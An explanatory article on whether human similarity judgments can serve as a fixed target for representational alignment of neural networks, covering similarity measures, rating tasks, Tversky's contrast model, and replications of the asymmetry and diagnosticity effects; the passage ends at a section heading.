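# Can human similarity judgments be a fixed alignment target?

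## What it means to train a model on human similarity judgments

Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a neural network, represent the same items with the same structure. Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all study it under different names. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys the three fields and proposes a common vocabulary. "Alignment" has a narrower sense here than in AI safety, where it concerns whether a system's goals and behaviour match human values (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*).

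One common way to study or increase representational alignment is to ask people which things are alike, then check whether a model places those things close together or adjust the model until it does. This method requires a human measure of similarity for the model to match, but researchers disagree about whether people have a single measure that stays the same for every question and purpose.

### Similarity inside a model

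A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*, which researchers treat as a point in a space. They usually take the embedding from one of the network's last layers, where it may have hundreds or thousands of numbers. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a toy model uses only two numbers and gives a cat the embedding (2, 0), a dog (3, 1) and a truck (1, 4).

The simplest measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers in two vectors and adds the results. Cat and dog score 2×3 + 0×1 = 6. Dog and truck score 3×1 + 1×4 = 7, so the dog is more like the truck than like the cat by this measure. The truck scores high partly because it is far from the origin, and vectors with larger numbers produce larger products. Cosine similarity removes that effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, so only the angle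 between them affects the score. The last column below holds invented ratings of the kind a person might give on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 6 | 0.95 | 6 |
| dog, truck | 7 | 0.54 | 2 |
| cat, truck | 2 | 0.24 | 1 |

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared cosine similarity with the dot product on a wide range of vision models. In those models, cosine nearly always agreed with people at least as well as the dot product did. Shah and colleagues warn that a given measure is not guaranteed in advance to match anything psychological, and that the choice of layer alone can change which items lie close together.

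### Three ways of asking people

In the simplest method, a judge sees two items and rates how similar they are. Kriegeskorte and Mur (2012) calculated in *Inverse MDS* that *n* items make (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs, so 10 items need 45 ratings and 100 items need 4,950. Judges may also start to use the scale differently because they can't see their earlier answers, so a 5 in the first few minutes may not mean the same as a 5 an hour later.

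In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. The answer implies that the remaining pair is the most similar of the three possible pairs, and people don't have to agree on what a rating such as 5 means. Some triplets are easy (cat, dog, candelabra) and some are nearly arbitrary (knife, table, candelabra). Each answer gives little information, so researchers need a large number of them. The widely used THINGS judgments come from this task.

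In the arrangement task, all the items appear as icons on a computer screen, and the judge drags similar items together and dissimilar ones apart. Each drag sets an icon's distance to every other icon at once, which saves a lot of time. But a screen has only two dimensions, and people may be comparing the items in many more ways than that. Kriegeskorte and Mur therefore have each judge arrange many subsets. Their algorithm tends to choose items that were crowded together in earlier arrangements, so that the judge can spread them out, and a second procedure combines all the arrangements into one estimate per pair.

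In their standard form these tasks leave the judge to decide which properties matter and how much. Kriegeskorte and Mur count this as a strength, since the researcher's own list of properties cannot bias the answers, and they accept the price, which is that the properties behind an answer stay unknown. The tasks do differ in what else is in view. A rating concerns one pair alone, while a triplet or a full screen supplies company. Kriegeskorte and Mur leave open whether that company distorts a judgment or anchors it. Either way the data end up in the same form, a table with one number for each pair. (Odd-one-out answers need an extra step, in which researchers fit an embedding to the choices and compute the table from it.)

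### Comparing a model with people

Researchers compare a model with a table of human similarities by computing a second table from the model's embeddings of the same items and correlating the two, a method called representational similarity analysis. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend correlating ranks rather than raw values, because there is seldom reason to expect a linear relation between two such different scales. In the toy example, the cosine column puts the three pairs in the same order as the human ratings, so the rank correlation is 1. The dot-product column swaps the top two pairs, so its correlation is 0.5. The procedure is still standard. For example, *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses cosine distances, human arrangements and a rank correlation. For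 odd-one-out data, a more direct score is the share of triplets in which the model's closest pair is the pair the human judge left together, where guessing would score one third.

No model can score perfectly, because people disagree and one set of predictions cannot match them all. Researchers therefore estimate a *noise ceiling*, the score that the true model would achieve given the noise in the data. Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound for it. For the upper bound, they convert all the judges' tables to ranks, average them, and correlate the average with each judge's own table. This estimate is too high because the average includes that judge's table. For the lower bound, they leave each judge out of the average before comparing, which gives an estimate that is a little too low because the average uses less data. For the THINGS triplets, the original researchers collected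 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and put the best attainable accuracy at about 67%, so a model that scores 60% is only about 7 percentage points below the ceiling.

A ceiling describes agreement on the task that produced it. People could agree closely on each of two questions about the same objects, and both ceilings would be high even if the answers to the two questions differed. Averaging also conceals that the mean table may not match any actual person's table. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) avoids this by comparing data and models with each participant's own arrangements, though these arrangements are laborious to collect.

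### Yardstick and training signal

The survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues distinguishes between using human judgments to measure a model's alignment and using them to increase it. Measurement evaluates a finished model without changing it. The 2022 comparison by Muttenthaler and colleagues, which used judgments this way, found almost no relation between how well a network classified images and how often it matched people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.099). Model size and architecture also had little effect on the match, while the training data and objective did matter. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained on coarse categories matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained to distinguish 1,000 classes.

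As a training signal, the judgments change the model. Rank correlation is no use for this, because a small change in an embedding usually leaves every rank where it was and so gives the training procedure no direction to move in. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, used a smooth substitute. For a triplet *i*, *j*, *k*, the model's probability that *i* and *j* are the closest pair is

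exp *s*(*i*, *j*) / [exp *s*(*i*, *j*) + exp *s*(*i*, *k*) + exp *s*(*j*, *k*)]

where *s* is the dot product of the adjusted embeddings. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula assigns to the human choice, averaged over all the triplets. In the toy example, a person who picks the truck as the odd one out has chosen a pair to which the model gives a probability of only 0.27, for a loss of 1.32. Training lowers the loss by raising the cat–dog similarity relative to the other two.

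The team left the networks unchanged and learned a single linear transformation of their embeddings. When the transformation was fitted to the human choices with few other constraints, only 12% of test images in one image-and-text model kept their nearest neighbour, and performance on other tasks fell. This is probably because the triplets were drawn at random and rarely contained, for example, three breeds of dog, so the answers mostly concerned broad categories and fitting them did not require preserving finer distinctions. A penalty that pulls the transformation towards a plain rescaling of the original space raised the figure to 74%, and a further loss term that penalises changes to the original local structure raised it to 76%. With both, the transformed embeddings were better than the originals for learning from few examples and spotting anomalies. AligNet, the method in *Aligning Machine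 and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), goes further and retrains the networks themselves.

An error in the table of human judgments therefore matters more in training than in testing, because models learn the error instead of only being ranked in the wrong order.

There is some evidence that the tasks measure a common structure. In the 2022 work, a transformation learned from odd-one-out choices also improved agreement with two sets of on-screen arrangements, which other people had made of other images. This supports a single target, but only to a limited extent, because people answered much the same open question in both tasks and neither task varied the purpose of the comparison.

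### Why researchers want this

One hope is that a model with human-like similarities will learn new categories from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human judgments. The most aligned models learned best from small samples, but the relation was U-shaped, and middling models often did worse than the least aligned. They had predicted this from information theory. In their analysis, a teacher describes a new object only by answering questions of the form "is it closer to *a* or to *b*?", and the student's own representation gives the opposite answer to a fraction ε of them. The useful information per answer is 1 + ε log ε + (1 − ε) log(1 − ε), with logarithms to base 2. This falls to zero when ε is one half and rises again as ε approaches 1, because a student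 who knows that nearly every answer is reversed can reverse them.

Another hope is that such training will reduce errors that no person would make. On a set of natural photographs that fool most image classifiers, the five models most aligned with human judgments, by one measure, were right about 60% of the time, compared with 31% for the five least aligned and 10% for five in the middle. These are correlations across existing models, which differ in many other ways, although Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected the overall correlations for ordinary classification accuracy. Alignment accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in how well models learned from a single example, and the link was weaker on images unlike those the human judges had seen. The transformation experiments are better evidence of causation because the researchers changed the similarities and performance changed with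 them.

The remaining reason is that people may find it easier to instruct a system that represents the world as they do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist watching the same reaction. They know the same materials but categorise them so differently that neither could learn much from the other's demonstration or easily explain what they value. On this view, people and a system need shared representations before they can share values. This is an argument from analogy, and the survey is more cautious. It notes that similar representations do not guarantee similar behaviour, and that systems with quite different representations can behave alike. Sucholutsky and Griffiths add that in fields such as protein folding, human similarity judgments may be the wrong thing to copy.

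### The fixed target

Using human similarity judgments to evaluate a model or as part of its training loss requires a function *s*(*i*, *j*) that takes two items and returns a number. The human judgments are a *fixed target* when each pair has a single value that depends only on the two items.

Such a function leaves out four things. The first is direction, so "how like a dog is a cat?" and "how like a cat is a dog?" must get the same answer. The second is the effect of the other options in view on similarity. A person's choice can change even when every similarity stays the same. If a wolf replaces the truck, the cat may become the odd one out, which a fixed target allows as long as the dog and wolf are the most similar pair. But a fixed target doesn't allow the wolf's presence to change the similarity of the cat and dog. The third is the property on which someone compares two things. A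 black cat and a black truck are alike in colour and in little else. The fourth is the person's goal. Someone with a sledge to move might class the dog with the truck, and someone choosing a pet would class it with the cat, without either of them naming a property. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge a related simplification in their survey, that comparing tables forces researchers to treat one representation of an item as canonical.

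Behind the practice stands an older theory, which *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) traces to the psychologist Roger Shepard, that similarity depends on distance in a mental space. Taken literally, the theory commits human judgments to the axioms that any distance *d* obeys:

- Minimality: *d*(*i*, *j*) ≥ *d*(*i*, *i*) = 0, so nothing is closer to an item than the item itself.
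- Symmetry: *d*(*i*, *j*) = *d*(*j*, *i*), so the distance is the same in both directions.
- Triangle inequality: *d*(*i*, *k*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *j*) + *d*(*j*, *k*), so a detour through a third item is never a short cut.

Straight-line distance between embeddings satisfies minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Two commonly used measures do not satisfy all three. The dot product of the toy cat with itself is 4, but with the dog it is 6, which breaks minimality. If distance is 1 minus the cosine, the distance from cat to truck is 0.76, but the distances from cat to dog and from dog to truck add up to only 0.51, which breaks the triangle inequality. Both measures are symmetric for any embeddings.

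## The country comparisons that tested whether similarity is symmetric

Until the 1970s, nearly every theory of similarity assumed that *a* is as similar to *b* as *b* is to *a*. Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) challenged that assumption and the other two axioms of distance.

Minimality implies that all items are equally similar to themselves. But when people judge whether two stimuli are the same or different, they recognise some identical pairs more reliably than others. In some recognition experiments, people mistake an object for a different one more often than they identify it correctly.

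Tversky used an example about countries to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are hardly alike. He accepted that such examples do not strictly refute the axiom, because the true zero of the ratings is unknown and a constant can be added to every dissimilarity. Dissimilarities of 2, 2 and 9 violate the inequality, but adding 5 to each gives 7, 7 and 14, which satisfy it. The country example works because the comparison switches from geography to politics, so it is really about the respect in which people compare things.

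Tversky's argument about symmetry began with language. In "the son resembles the father", the son is the *subject* of the comparison and the father is the *referent*, and people seldom say it the other way round. They also say that an ellipse is like a circle and that North Korea is like China. The referent is usually the more prominent or typical thing. Tversky claimed that this preference carries over to judgments, so that people rate North Korea as more similar to China than China is to North Korea. This claim had to be tested by experiment, because people could prefer one phrasing and still give both the same rating.

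### The contrast model

Tversky's alternative describes each item by a set of features instead of a position in a space. A feature can be a part, such as a mouth, a concrete property, such as colour, or something abstract, such as complexity. Tversky supposed that people know far more about an item than they use, and that they draw up a short list of relevant features for the task at hand. If *A* and *B* are the feature sets of items *a* and *b*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

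*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

*A* ∩ *B* contains the features that the items share, *A* − *B* those that only the subject has, and *B* − *A* those that only the referent has. The function *f* measures the salience of a set of features, meaning how much they count. The weights θ, α and β are never negative and may change with the task. For example, people seem to give shared features more weight when they judge similarity than when they judge difference. Tversky thought that salience also depends partly on which other items are being considered (the diagnosticity effect).

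The formula allows α and β to be equal. Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati added a *focusing hypothesis*, that people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the referent, which makes α larger than β. In their example, a toy train is quite similar to a real train because the real train shares most of its features. A real train is less similar to a toy train because it has many features that the toy lacks, and these count heavily when the real train is the subject.

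Suppose that a prominent item *p* and a less prominent item *q* share 4 features, that *q* has 1 feature of its own and *p* has 5, and that each feature has a salience of 1. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

- *s*(*q*, *p*) = 4 − 0.8×1 − 0.2×5 = 2.2
- *s*(*p*, *q*) = 4 − 0.8×5 − 0.2×1 = −0.2

The scale has no natural zero, so the negative result has no special meaning. Only the gap of 2.4 between the two directions matters. It disappears if α equals β (at 0.5 each, both directions give 1) or if the two items have equally salient features of their own.

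Tversky derived the formula from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. One is that similarity rises when items gain shared features or lose distinctive ones, so a block letter E should be more like F than like I. Another is that the effect of any two of the three feature sets on the ranking does not depend on the third. Given these and a few more technical conditions, he proved that some salience function and set of weights will reproduce the ranking. To test the assumptions, a researcher must still decide what the features are, and Tversky acknowledged that the assumptions may hold under one choice and fail under another.

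There is a simple way to see where the asymmetry comes from. If salience adds up across features, then *f*(*A* − *B*) = *f*(*A*) − *f*(*A* ∩ *B*), and the formula becomes

*s*(*a*, *b*) = (θ + α + β)*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A*) − β*f*(*B*)

The overlap term is the same in both directions, so the gap between *s*(*a*, *b*) and *s*(*b*, *a*) is (α − β)[*f*(*B*) − *f*(*A*)], which depends only on the total salience of each item. In the example, the totals are 9 and 5, so the gap is again 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Even if Tversky was right about direction, a model could therefore keep one symmetric value per pair and add a single number per item. The psychologist Robert Nosofsky defended geometric models on similar grounds in 1991, arguing that asymmetries often reflect properties of individual items.

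### Tversky and Gati's experiment

Tversky and Gati (1978), in *Studies of Similarity*, tested the prediction on social science students at two Israeli universities. They chose 21 pairs of countries in which one country was much more prominent, such as the United States and Mexico or Belgium and Luxembourg. For every pair, more than two-thirds of a group of 68 students agreed with them about which country was more prominent. Another 69 students chose between "*p* is similar to *q*" and "*q* is similar to *p*". In 20 of the 21 pairs, over 80% preferred the phrase that put the more prominent country second, as the referent. The exception was the United States and the Soviet Union, at 66%.

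Two more groups of 77 people then rated similarity from 1 to 20. Each person saw each pair in only one order, so if one group rated "the degree to which Red China is similar to North Korea", the other rated the reverse. The prominent country came first in about half the pairs on each list.

Ratings were on average 0.42 points higher when the prominent country was the referent (*t* = 2.99, *p* < 0.01). Participants rated the United States' similarity to Mexico at 6.46, and Mexico's similarity to the United States at about 7.6. Not every pair fit this pattern, and the ratings for West Germany and Austria differed slightly in the other direction. When two groups of 23 rated difference instead, ratings were 0.63 points higher for how much the prominent country differed from the other than for the reverse, as the contrast model predicts.

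The effect was small even in this study. Average ratings ran from about 3.4 for the Soviet Union and Israel to about 17 for the United States and Canada, so the choice of countries mattered far more than their order. A symmetric table of ratings would have lost little information. The result was important mainly as an argument against the theory that similarity is a distance, because a distance must be the same in both directions.

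### The replications

Aguilar and Medin (1999), in *Asymmetries of comparison*, tried to extend the asymmetry to a wider range of items but failed to reproduce it. In their first experiment, 84 students at Northwestern University rated 12 pairs of countries and 12 pairs of animals for similarity from 1 to 9. Different students rated each direction. Five of the country pairs came from the original list. The ratings were almost identical in both directions, whether or not pairs from other categories were mixed in. A follow-up that named the property being compared ("with respect to size") found no asymmetry either.

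The second experiment used 30 varied pairs, such as zebra and skunk, and 261 students at the University of Michigan. Ratings again showed no reliable asymmetry. One could argue that the items tested the theory poorly, because the two measures of prominence, direct judgments and preferred word order, were only weakly related here, whereas they had agreed almost perfectly for Tversky and Gati. But the direction of comparison did affect what people thought about, even though it did not reliably change the ratings. Some of the students listed the features that came to mind, and they named more distinctive features for the subject than for the referent in 23 of 29 pairs, as the focusing hypothesis predicts.

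Aguilar and Medin did find an asymmetry in their third experiment. They chose 12 pairs on which the measures of prominence agreed, and had each person rate both directions in succession. The average rating was 4.22 with the prominent item as referent and 3.97 with it as subject. But putting a question next to its reverse may suggest to people that the answers should differ. Aguilar and Medin also repeated a 1996 experiment by Catrambone, Beike and Niedenthal that had found a small asymmetry between familiar and unfamiliar countries. Using the same materials and procedure, they got a gap of less than a tenth of a point, which was not reliable. They concluded that asymmetries in ratings appear only "under quite circumscribed conditions".

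*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which repeated 28 published findings with preregistered plans, included a much larger test, in which 3,549 people rated similarity. For each person, the researchers took the average rating with the prominent country second and subtracted the average with it first. The effect size *d*, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation, was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.04.

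Klein and colleagues describe the overall effect as near zero and opposite in direction to the original. The reversal comes from their analysis by country pair, in which the average was 9.42 with the less prominent country first and 9.43 with the more prominent one first (*d* = −0.04, with an interval from −0.35 to 0.26). Their analysis by person leans very slightly in the original direction, and neither result differs reliably from zero. They give the original effect size as 0.48, but this appears to come from a formula for two separate groups. Calculated the same way as their own figure, the original effect is about 0.24, which is still far outside the interval from the analysis by person.

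| Study | Scale | Who saw both orders of a pair | Gap in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Gati, countries | 1–20 | nobody | 0.42 |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries only | 1–9 | nobody | 0.09 |
| Aguilar and Medin, countries among other pairs | 1–9 | nobody | −0.04 |
| Aguilar and Medin, 30 varied pairs, ratings only | 1–9 | nobody | −0.06 |
| Aguilar and Medin, 12 selected pairs | 1–9 | everybody | 0.25 |
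| Klein and colleagues, countries | 1–20 | nobody | −0.01 |

Klein and colleagues found no more variation between their 49 samples than chance would produce. Only one sample showed a significant effect, and it was in the opposite direction to the original. A defender of the original result could argue that prominence depends on the judge, and that students in Israel in the 1970s saw the world differently from later participants, but then the effect should probably have been larger in some places than in others. FORRT's *Studies of Similarity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the study by Klein and colleagues as the only recorded replication and as a failure, although Aguilar and Medin had reused some of the same pairs two decades earlier.

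The failed replication also changes how to interpret tests of AI systems. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tested eight language models on the 21 country pairs, using 96 combinations of model, prompt style and temperature (a setting for how random the answers are). Most combinations showed no significant asymmetry. This differs from Tversky and Gati's results, which the study used as its human benchmark, but is consistent with the results from the 3,549 people in Many Labs 2.

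### The geometric reply

While the asymmetry still looked secure, the psychologist Carol Krumhansl tried to fit it into a space. Her 1978 model adds a correction to the distance *d* for how crowded the space is around each item:

*d*′(*x*, *y*) = *d*(*x*, *y*) + α*D*(*x*) + β*D*(*y*)

*D* is the local density, for instance the number of other items within a certain radius. The idea is that people make finer distinctions where there are many similar items, so items in a crowded region seem more dissimilar. Suppose two items are 3 units apart, one has 5 close neighbours and the other has 1, α is 0.3, and β is 0.1. The dissimilarity is 4.6 with the crowded item as the subject and 3.8 with the other as the subject. Here too, all of the asymmetry comes from one number per item. The model also allows an item to differ from itself, by (α + β)*D*(*x*), which accounts for the failures of minimality.

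Early support for the density hypothesis came from reanalyses of older data, such as people's confusions between Morse code signals. When pairs of signals were equally far apart, people confused those in crowded regions less often. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, objected that many of these analyses estimated density from the same data it was supposed to explain, and that crowded items also tend to differ in other ways, such as typicality. Corter therefore varied density directly.

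In the first of six experiments, 51 students rated ellipses of various heights and widths. Everyone saw the same nine ellipses plus three extra ones. The extra ellipses closely resembled one target ellipse for one group and a different target for the other. If density matters, the extra ellipses should make the target they resemble seem less similar to the rest. They did not, and two further rating experiments, with schematic faces and letter-like figures, had the same result. In all three, the small differences were in the opposite direction from the one the hypothesis predicted. Two experiments on telling briefly flashed figures apart also found no reliable effect.

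Only the last experiment, in which people named a flashed letter, found an effect of density. Adding F and P to the set made people less likely to answer "E", but the density around the letter shown had no effect. Corter concluded that density affects which answer people choose but not how similar the letters are. This positive result is weak because it is significant only on a one-sided test. The experiments varied density and did not reverse the direction of comparison, so they test Krumhansl's proposed mechanism more than asymmetry itself. If the asymmetry in ratings is close to zero, there is also less for the density model to explain.

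### Dot products and a trainable contrast model

The dot product and cosine similarity are symmetric, because multiplying two numbers gives the same result in either order. They stay symmetric after a learned linear transformation of the embeddings, such as the one Muttenthaler and colleagues used, if the same transformation applies to both items. A network can get an asymmetric score by transforming the subject and the referent differently before taking the dot product. The attention layers in language models already do something like this, using separate transformations for the two sides of each comparison.

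*Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) builds the contrast model into a neural network. In the contrast model, an item either has a feature or lacks it, but training needs quantities that change smoothly. The paper therefore represents items and features as vectors. An item has a feature if the dot product of their vectors is positive, and the size of the dot product is the amount of the feature. The network learns the feature vectors along with θ, α and β.

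The toy cat (2, 0) and dog (3, 1) show this if the two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cat has 2 units of the first feature and none of the second. The dog has 3 of the first and 1 of the second. One option in the method counts the smaller amount of each shared feature, which gives an overlap of 2, and counts as distinctive only features the other item lacks entirely. The cat then has no distinctive features and the dog has 1 unit. With the same weights as before, the similarity of cat to dog is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8, and the similarity of dog to cat is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

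Doumbouya and colleagues used this calculation in place of ordinary linear layers, which compare an input with each output's learned prototype by taking a dot product. When they replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained only that layer to recognise bird species, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 44.9%. When they trained the whole network from its usual starting point, the advantage almost disappeared (83.7% against 83.6%). They also tried the method in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

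| GPT-2 training | Input and output share word vectors | Ordinary layers | Contrast-model layers | Change in number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from scratch | no | 134.06 | 117.59 | −28.5% |
| from scratch | yes | 136.04 | 125.86 | −34.8% |
| from released weights | no | 34.85 | 32.31 | +7.7% |
| from released weights | yes | 19.99 | 20.46 | +20.2% |

The ordinary layers scored higher in the last row, which also has by far the best scores. In the other rows, the contrast-model figure is the best of many settings the team tried, and there are no error bars because repeating the runs would have cost too much. Training can also be unreliable. On XOR, a simple logical function that a single linear layer cannot compute, the best way of combining features reached full accuracy in only about half the runs.

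These results show that the contrast model can work as a network component. They are not evidence that human similarity is asymmetric, because the networks learned from bird labels and text, and nobody compared them with human similarity judgments. The gains could also come from the new layer's non-linearity or, in the bird experiments, its extra parameters, rather than from asymmetry. Doumbouya and colleagues report that α ended up larger than β in the bird network, as Tversky would have expected, but that network compares a photograph with a learned prototype, and these differ in much more than prominence. The paper gives human asymmetry as a reason for abandoning the dot product but cites neither Aguilar and Medin nor Many Labs 2.

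### How much asymmetry an objective should allow for

For ordinary similarity ratings, the best estimate of the asymmetry is about zero. If individual scores in Many Labs 2 varied about as much as in the original study, the upper end of its confidence interval is less than a tenth of a point on the 20-point scale. That is too small to justify replacing a symmetric measure, and a model trained to match it would mostly be fitting noise.

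The tasks that supply most training data would not reveal an asymmetry, because someone who picks the odd one out of three pictures, or arranges them on a screen, is not comparing a subject with a referent. Tversky and Gati expected symmetry when people are asked how similar two things are *to each other*. Researchers who collect ratings can show each pair in a random order and average the results. If they suspect that direction matters for their items, they can collect ratings in both orders, add one learned number per item, and keep these numbers only if they improve predictions on new judgments. This would cover the contrast model with additive salience without rebuilding the network.

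Direction has clearer effects on some other tasks. It affects which features people list, and it strongly affected which phrase Tversky and Gati's students preferred. It may also matter for analogies. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) asked people how alike the relations in two pairs of words were, and found that for some comparisons the answer depended on which pair came first. After "angry : smile", a reader may interpret "exhausted : run" as another case of not wanting to do something. In the reverse order, the reader may first think that running makes people exhausted, a relation that does not fit "angry : smile" because smiling does not make people angry. The researchers tested each comparison separately, so a few of the differences could be due to chance. A model that writes comparisons or completes analogies may therefore need to represent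 direction. It would have to learn this from data on wording and analogy, because similarity ratings contain almost no information about it.

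## The faces and countries that tested whether other options change similarity

A fixed target gives two items the same similarity whatever other options are shown. Tversky tested this in 1977 with drawings of faces. People saw a neutral face above three others and chose the one most similar to it. One of the three always frowned and another always smiled. The third, the *distractor*, was a second smiling face for one group of 50 people and a second frowning face for another 50.

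| Distractor | Chose the original frowning face | Chose the original smiling face | Chose the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| frowning | 12% | 80% | 8% |

The frowning face's share was 32 points higher when the distractor smiled, and the smiling face's share was 38 points higher when the distractor frowned.

Tversky explained this by the way people sort things. People often divide a set of objects into clusters, which leaves them less to keep track of, and the features that separate the clusters then count for more. For example, the feature "real" doesn't help people sort a set of ordinary animals, but it does once the set includes a centaur and a mermaid. When two of the four faces smile, the obvious division is between smiling and not smiling, which puts the neutral face with the frowning one. When two frown, the neutral face goes with the smiling one. These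 were the most common divisions when other groups of 25 people sorted the faces into pairs. In the contrast model, each face keeps its features but their salience changes. This is the *diagnosticity effect*, in which a distractor changes how similar the other items are by making a different feature useful for sorting.

Tversky repeated the test with 20 sets of countries. In one set, people chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. One group of 35 chose from Sweden, Hungary and Poland, and another group chose from Sweden, Hungary and Norway. With Poland in the set, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. With Norway, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary.

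The shift for Austria was much larger than for most of the 20 sets, which averaged only 9 points. In the version that Tversky and Gati published, two groups of 33 people ranked the three countries, and how often a country came first changed by an average of 11 points (about 12, according to later researchers). Sweden's shift fell from 35 points to 3 in that version, and Hungary's from 24 to 15. The distractors affected sorting far more, changing the share of people who paired the target with one country rather than the other by an average of 61 points.

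### How a split vote can look like a change in similarity

Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995), in *Comparison and choice*, pointed out that the share of judges choosing each face could change even if every similarity stayed the same. Suppose 50 of 100 judges always find a neutral face more like a frowning face than a smiling one, and the other 50 always find the opposite. A judge who finds two faces equally good matches picks one at random.

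| Distractor | Original frowning face | Original smiling face | Distractor's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| frowning | 25 | 50 | 25 |

Each original face gains 25 points when the distractor resembles its rival, as the diagnosticity effect predicts, but no judge has changed their mind. The judges who favor the rival's type of face are now divided between the rival and the distractor. Economists see the same *substitution effect* when a new chocolate ice cream takes more customers from other ice creams than from crisps.

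Having each judge rank all three faces solves the problem. The researcher can then ignore the distractor and count how many judges placed the original frowning face above the original smiling one. In the example, that count is 50 with either distractor. Apart from random error, it can change only if some judges reverse their order of the two faces, which can't happen if similarities are fixed. Tversky reported that a ranking version gave the same result as choices, but Tversky and Gati's analysis used only the first-ranked country, so their rankings were open to the same objection.

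The choices alone can also test whether similarities are fixed. Anyone who picks the frowning face when the distractor smiles must find it more similar than the original smiling face. If similarities are fixed, that person will not pick the original smiling face when the distractor frowns, so the frowning face's share in the first set and the smiling face's share in the second cannot add up to more than 100%, except by chance. For Austria the sum is 49 + 60 = 109%. Medin and colleagues considered this unambiguous evidence of a real effect, but with groups of 35, chance could easily produce an excess of 9 points. The faces are better evidence, with a sum of 44 + 80 = 124% from groups of 50, so substitution alone probably does not explain Tversky's result. The sum can be below 100% even when there is some diagnosticity effect.

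Medin and colleagues also reported unpublished work in which Medin and Kroll had people rank geometric shapes. People ranked the option that the diagnosticity effect should favour above its rival 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effect was reliable but small.

Ratings also avoid substitution, because nobody has to choose. Tversky and Gati asked people to rate the similarity of neighbouring countries from 1 to 20. Some people saw only American pairs or only European pairs, and others saw a mixture. "European" should matter more in a list that also contains American countries, and the same pairs did average 0.57 points higher in the mixed lists. But nearly all of the rise was in the American pairs, which gained about 1 point on average, while the European pairs gained about 0.1. The statistical test treated the 16 pairs as independent, although only four groups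 of people rated them. One group that happened to give low ratings could have produced most of the difference.

### Choices and rankings compared

Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, repeated both experiments with larger, preregistered samples. An earlier replication with 125 people in China and Australia had found no reliable shift. Lakens had also run the faces test on two introductory psychology classes, and the results went slightly in the opposite direction from Tversky's prediction.

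Everyone in the new similarity tests first chose the most similar option, as in the original, and then ranked all three. Separate groups did the sorting. The table gives the shifts in percentage points, with positive numbers in the direction the diagnosticity effect predicts. Choices have two shifts, one for each of the two original options.

| Study | People | Shifts in choices | Shift in rankings |
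|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: faces, Dutch students | 254 | −6.3 and 0.8 | −2.9 |
| 1b: faces, American online workers | 202 | 13.8 and 22.7 | 17.5 |
| 2a: countries, Dutch students | 198 | 5.6 and 9.8 | −1.2 |
| 2b: countries, American online workers | 201 | 1.2 and 7.4 | 1.2 |

The paper reports the ranking shift in Study 1a as both positive and negative, but its counts give a negative shift. When the distractor smiled, 42 of 126 people ranked the frowning face above the smiling one, compared with 46 of 127 when the distractor frowned.

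Across the four studies, the average effect on choices was *d* = 0.23 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.43), so Tversky's pattern replicated, but at a smaller size. The average effect on rankings was *d* = 0.09 (interval −0.07 to 0.25). These intervals overlap a great deal, and both averages combine studies that disagreed, so the averages alone are weak evidence that substitution caused the shifts in choices.

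The country studies are more informative. Their average shifts were 7.8 and 4.4 points in choices, but close to zero in rankings. The margin of error on each ranking figure is about 3 points, so an effect as large as the original 11 points is unlikely.

The sorting results also fit poorly with Tversky's explanation. The distractor changed how people sorted the faces and nearly every set of countries, and 78% to 89% of people divided the faces as predicted. If sorting alters similarity, the rankings should have changed too, but they did so only in Study 1b. There, 47 of 93 people ranked the frowning face above the smiling one when the distractor smiled, compared with 35 of 106 when it frowned.

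Evers and Lakens suggest that Study 1b may be a false positive, or that the effect occurs only when people can see the relevant features instead of having to remember facts about countries. The second suggestion doesn't explain Study 1a, which used the same faces. In the two face studies combined, 41% of people ranked the frowning face higher when the distractor smiled and 35% when it frowned, a gap that chance could easily produce. A small effect on faces remains possible, but an average effect as large as the one Tversky found looks unlikely.

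### Distractors that help the option they resemble

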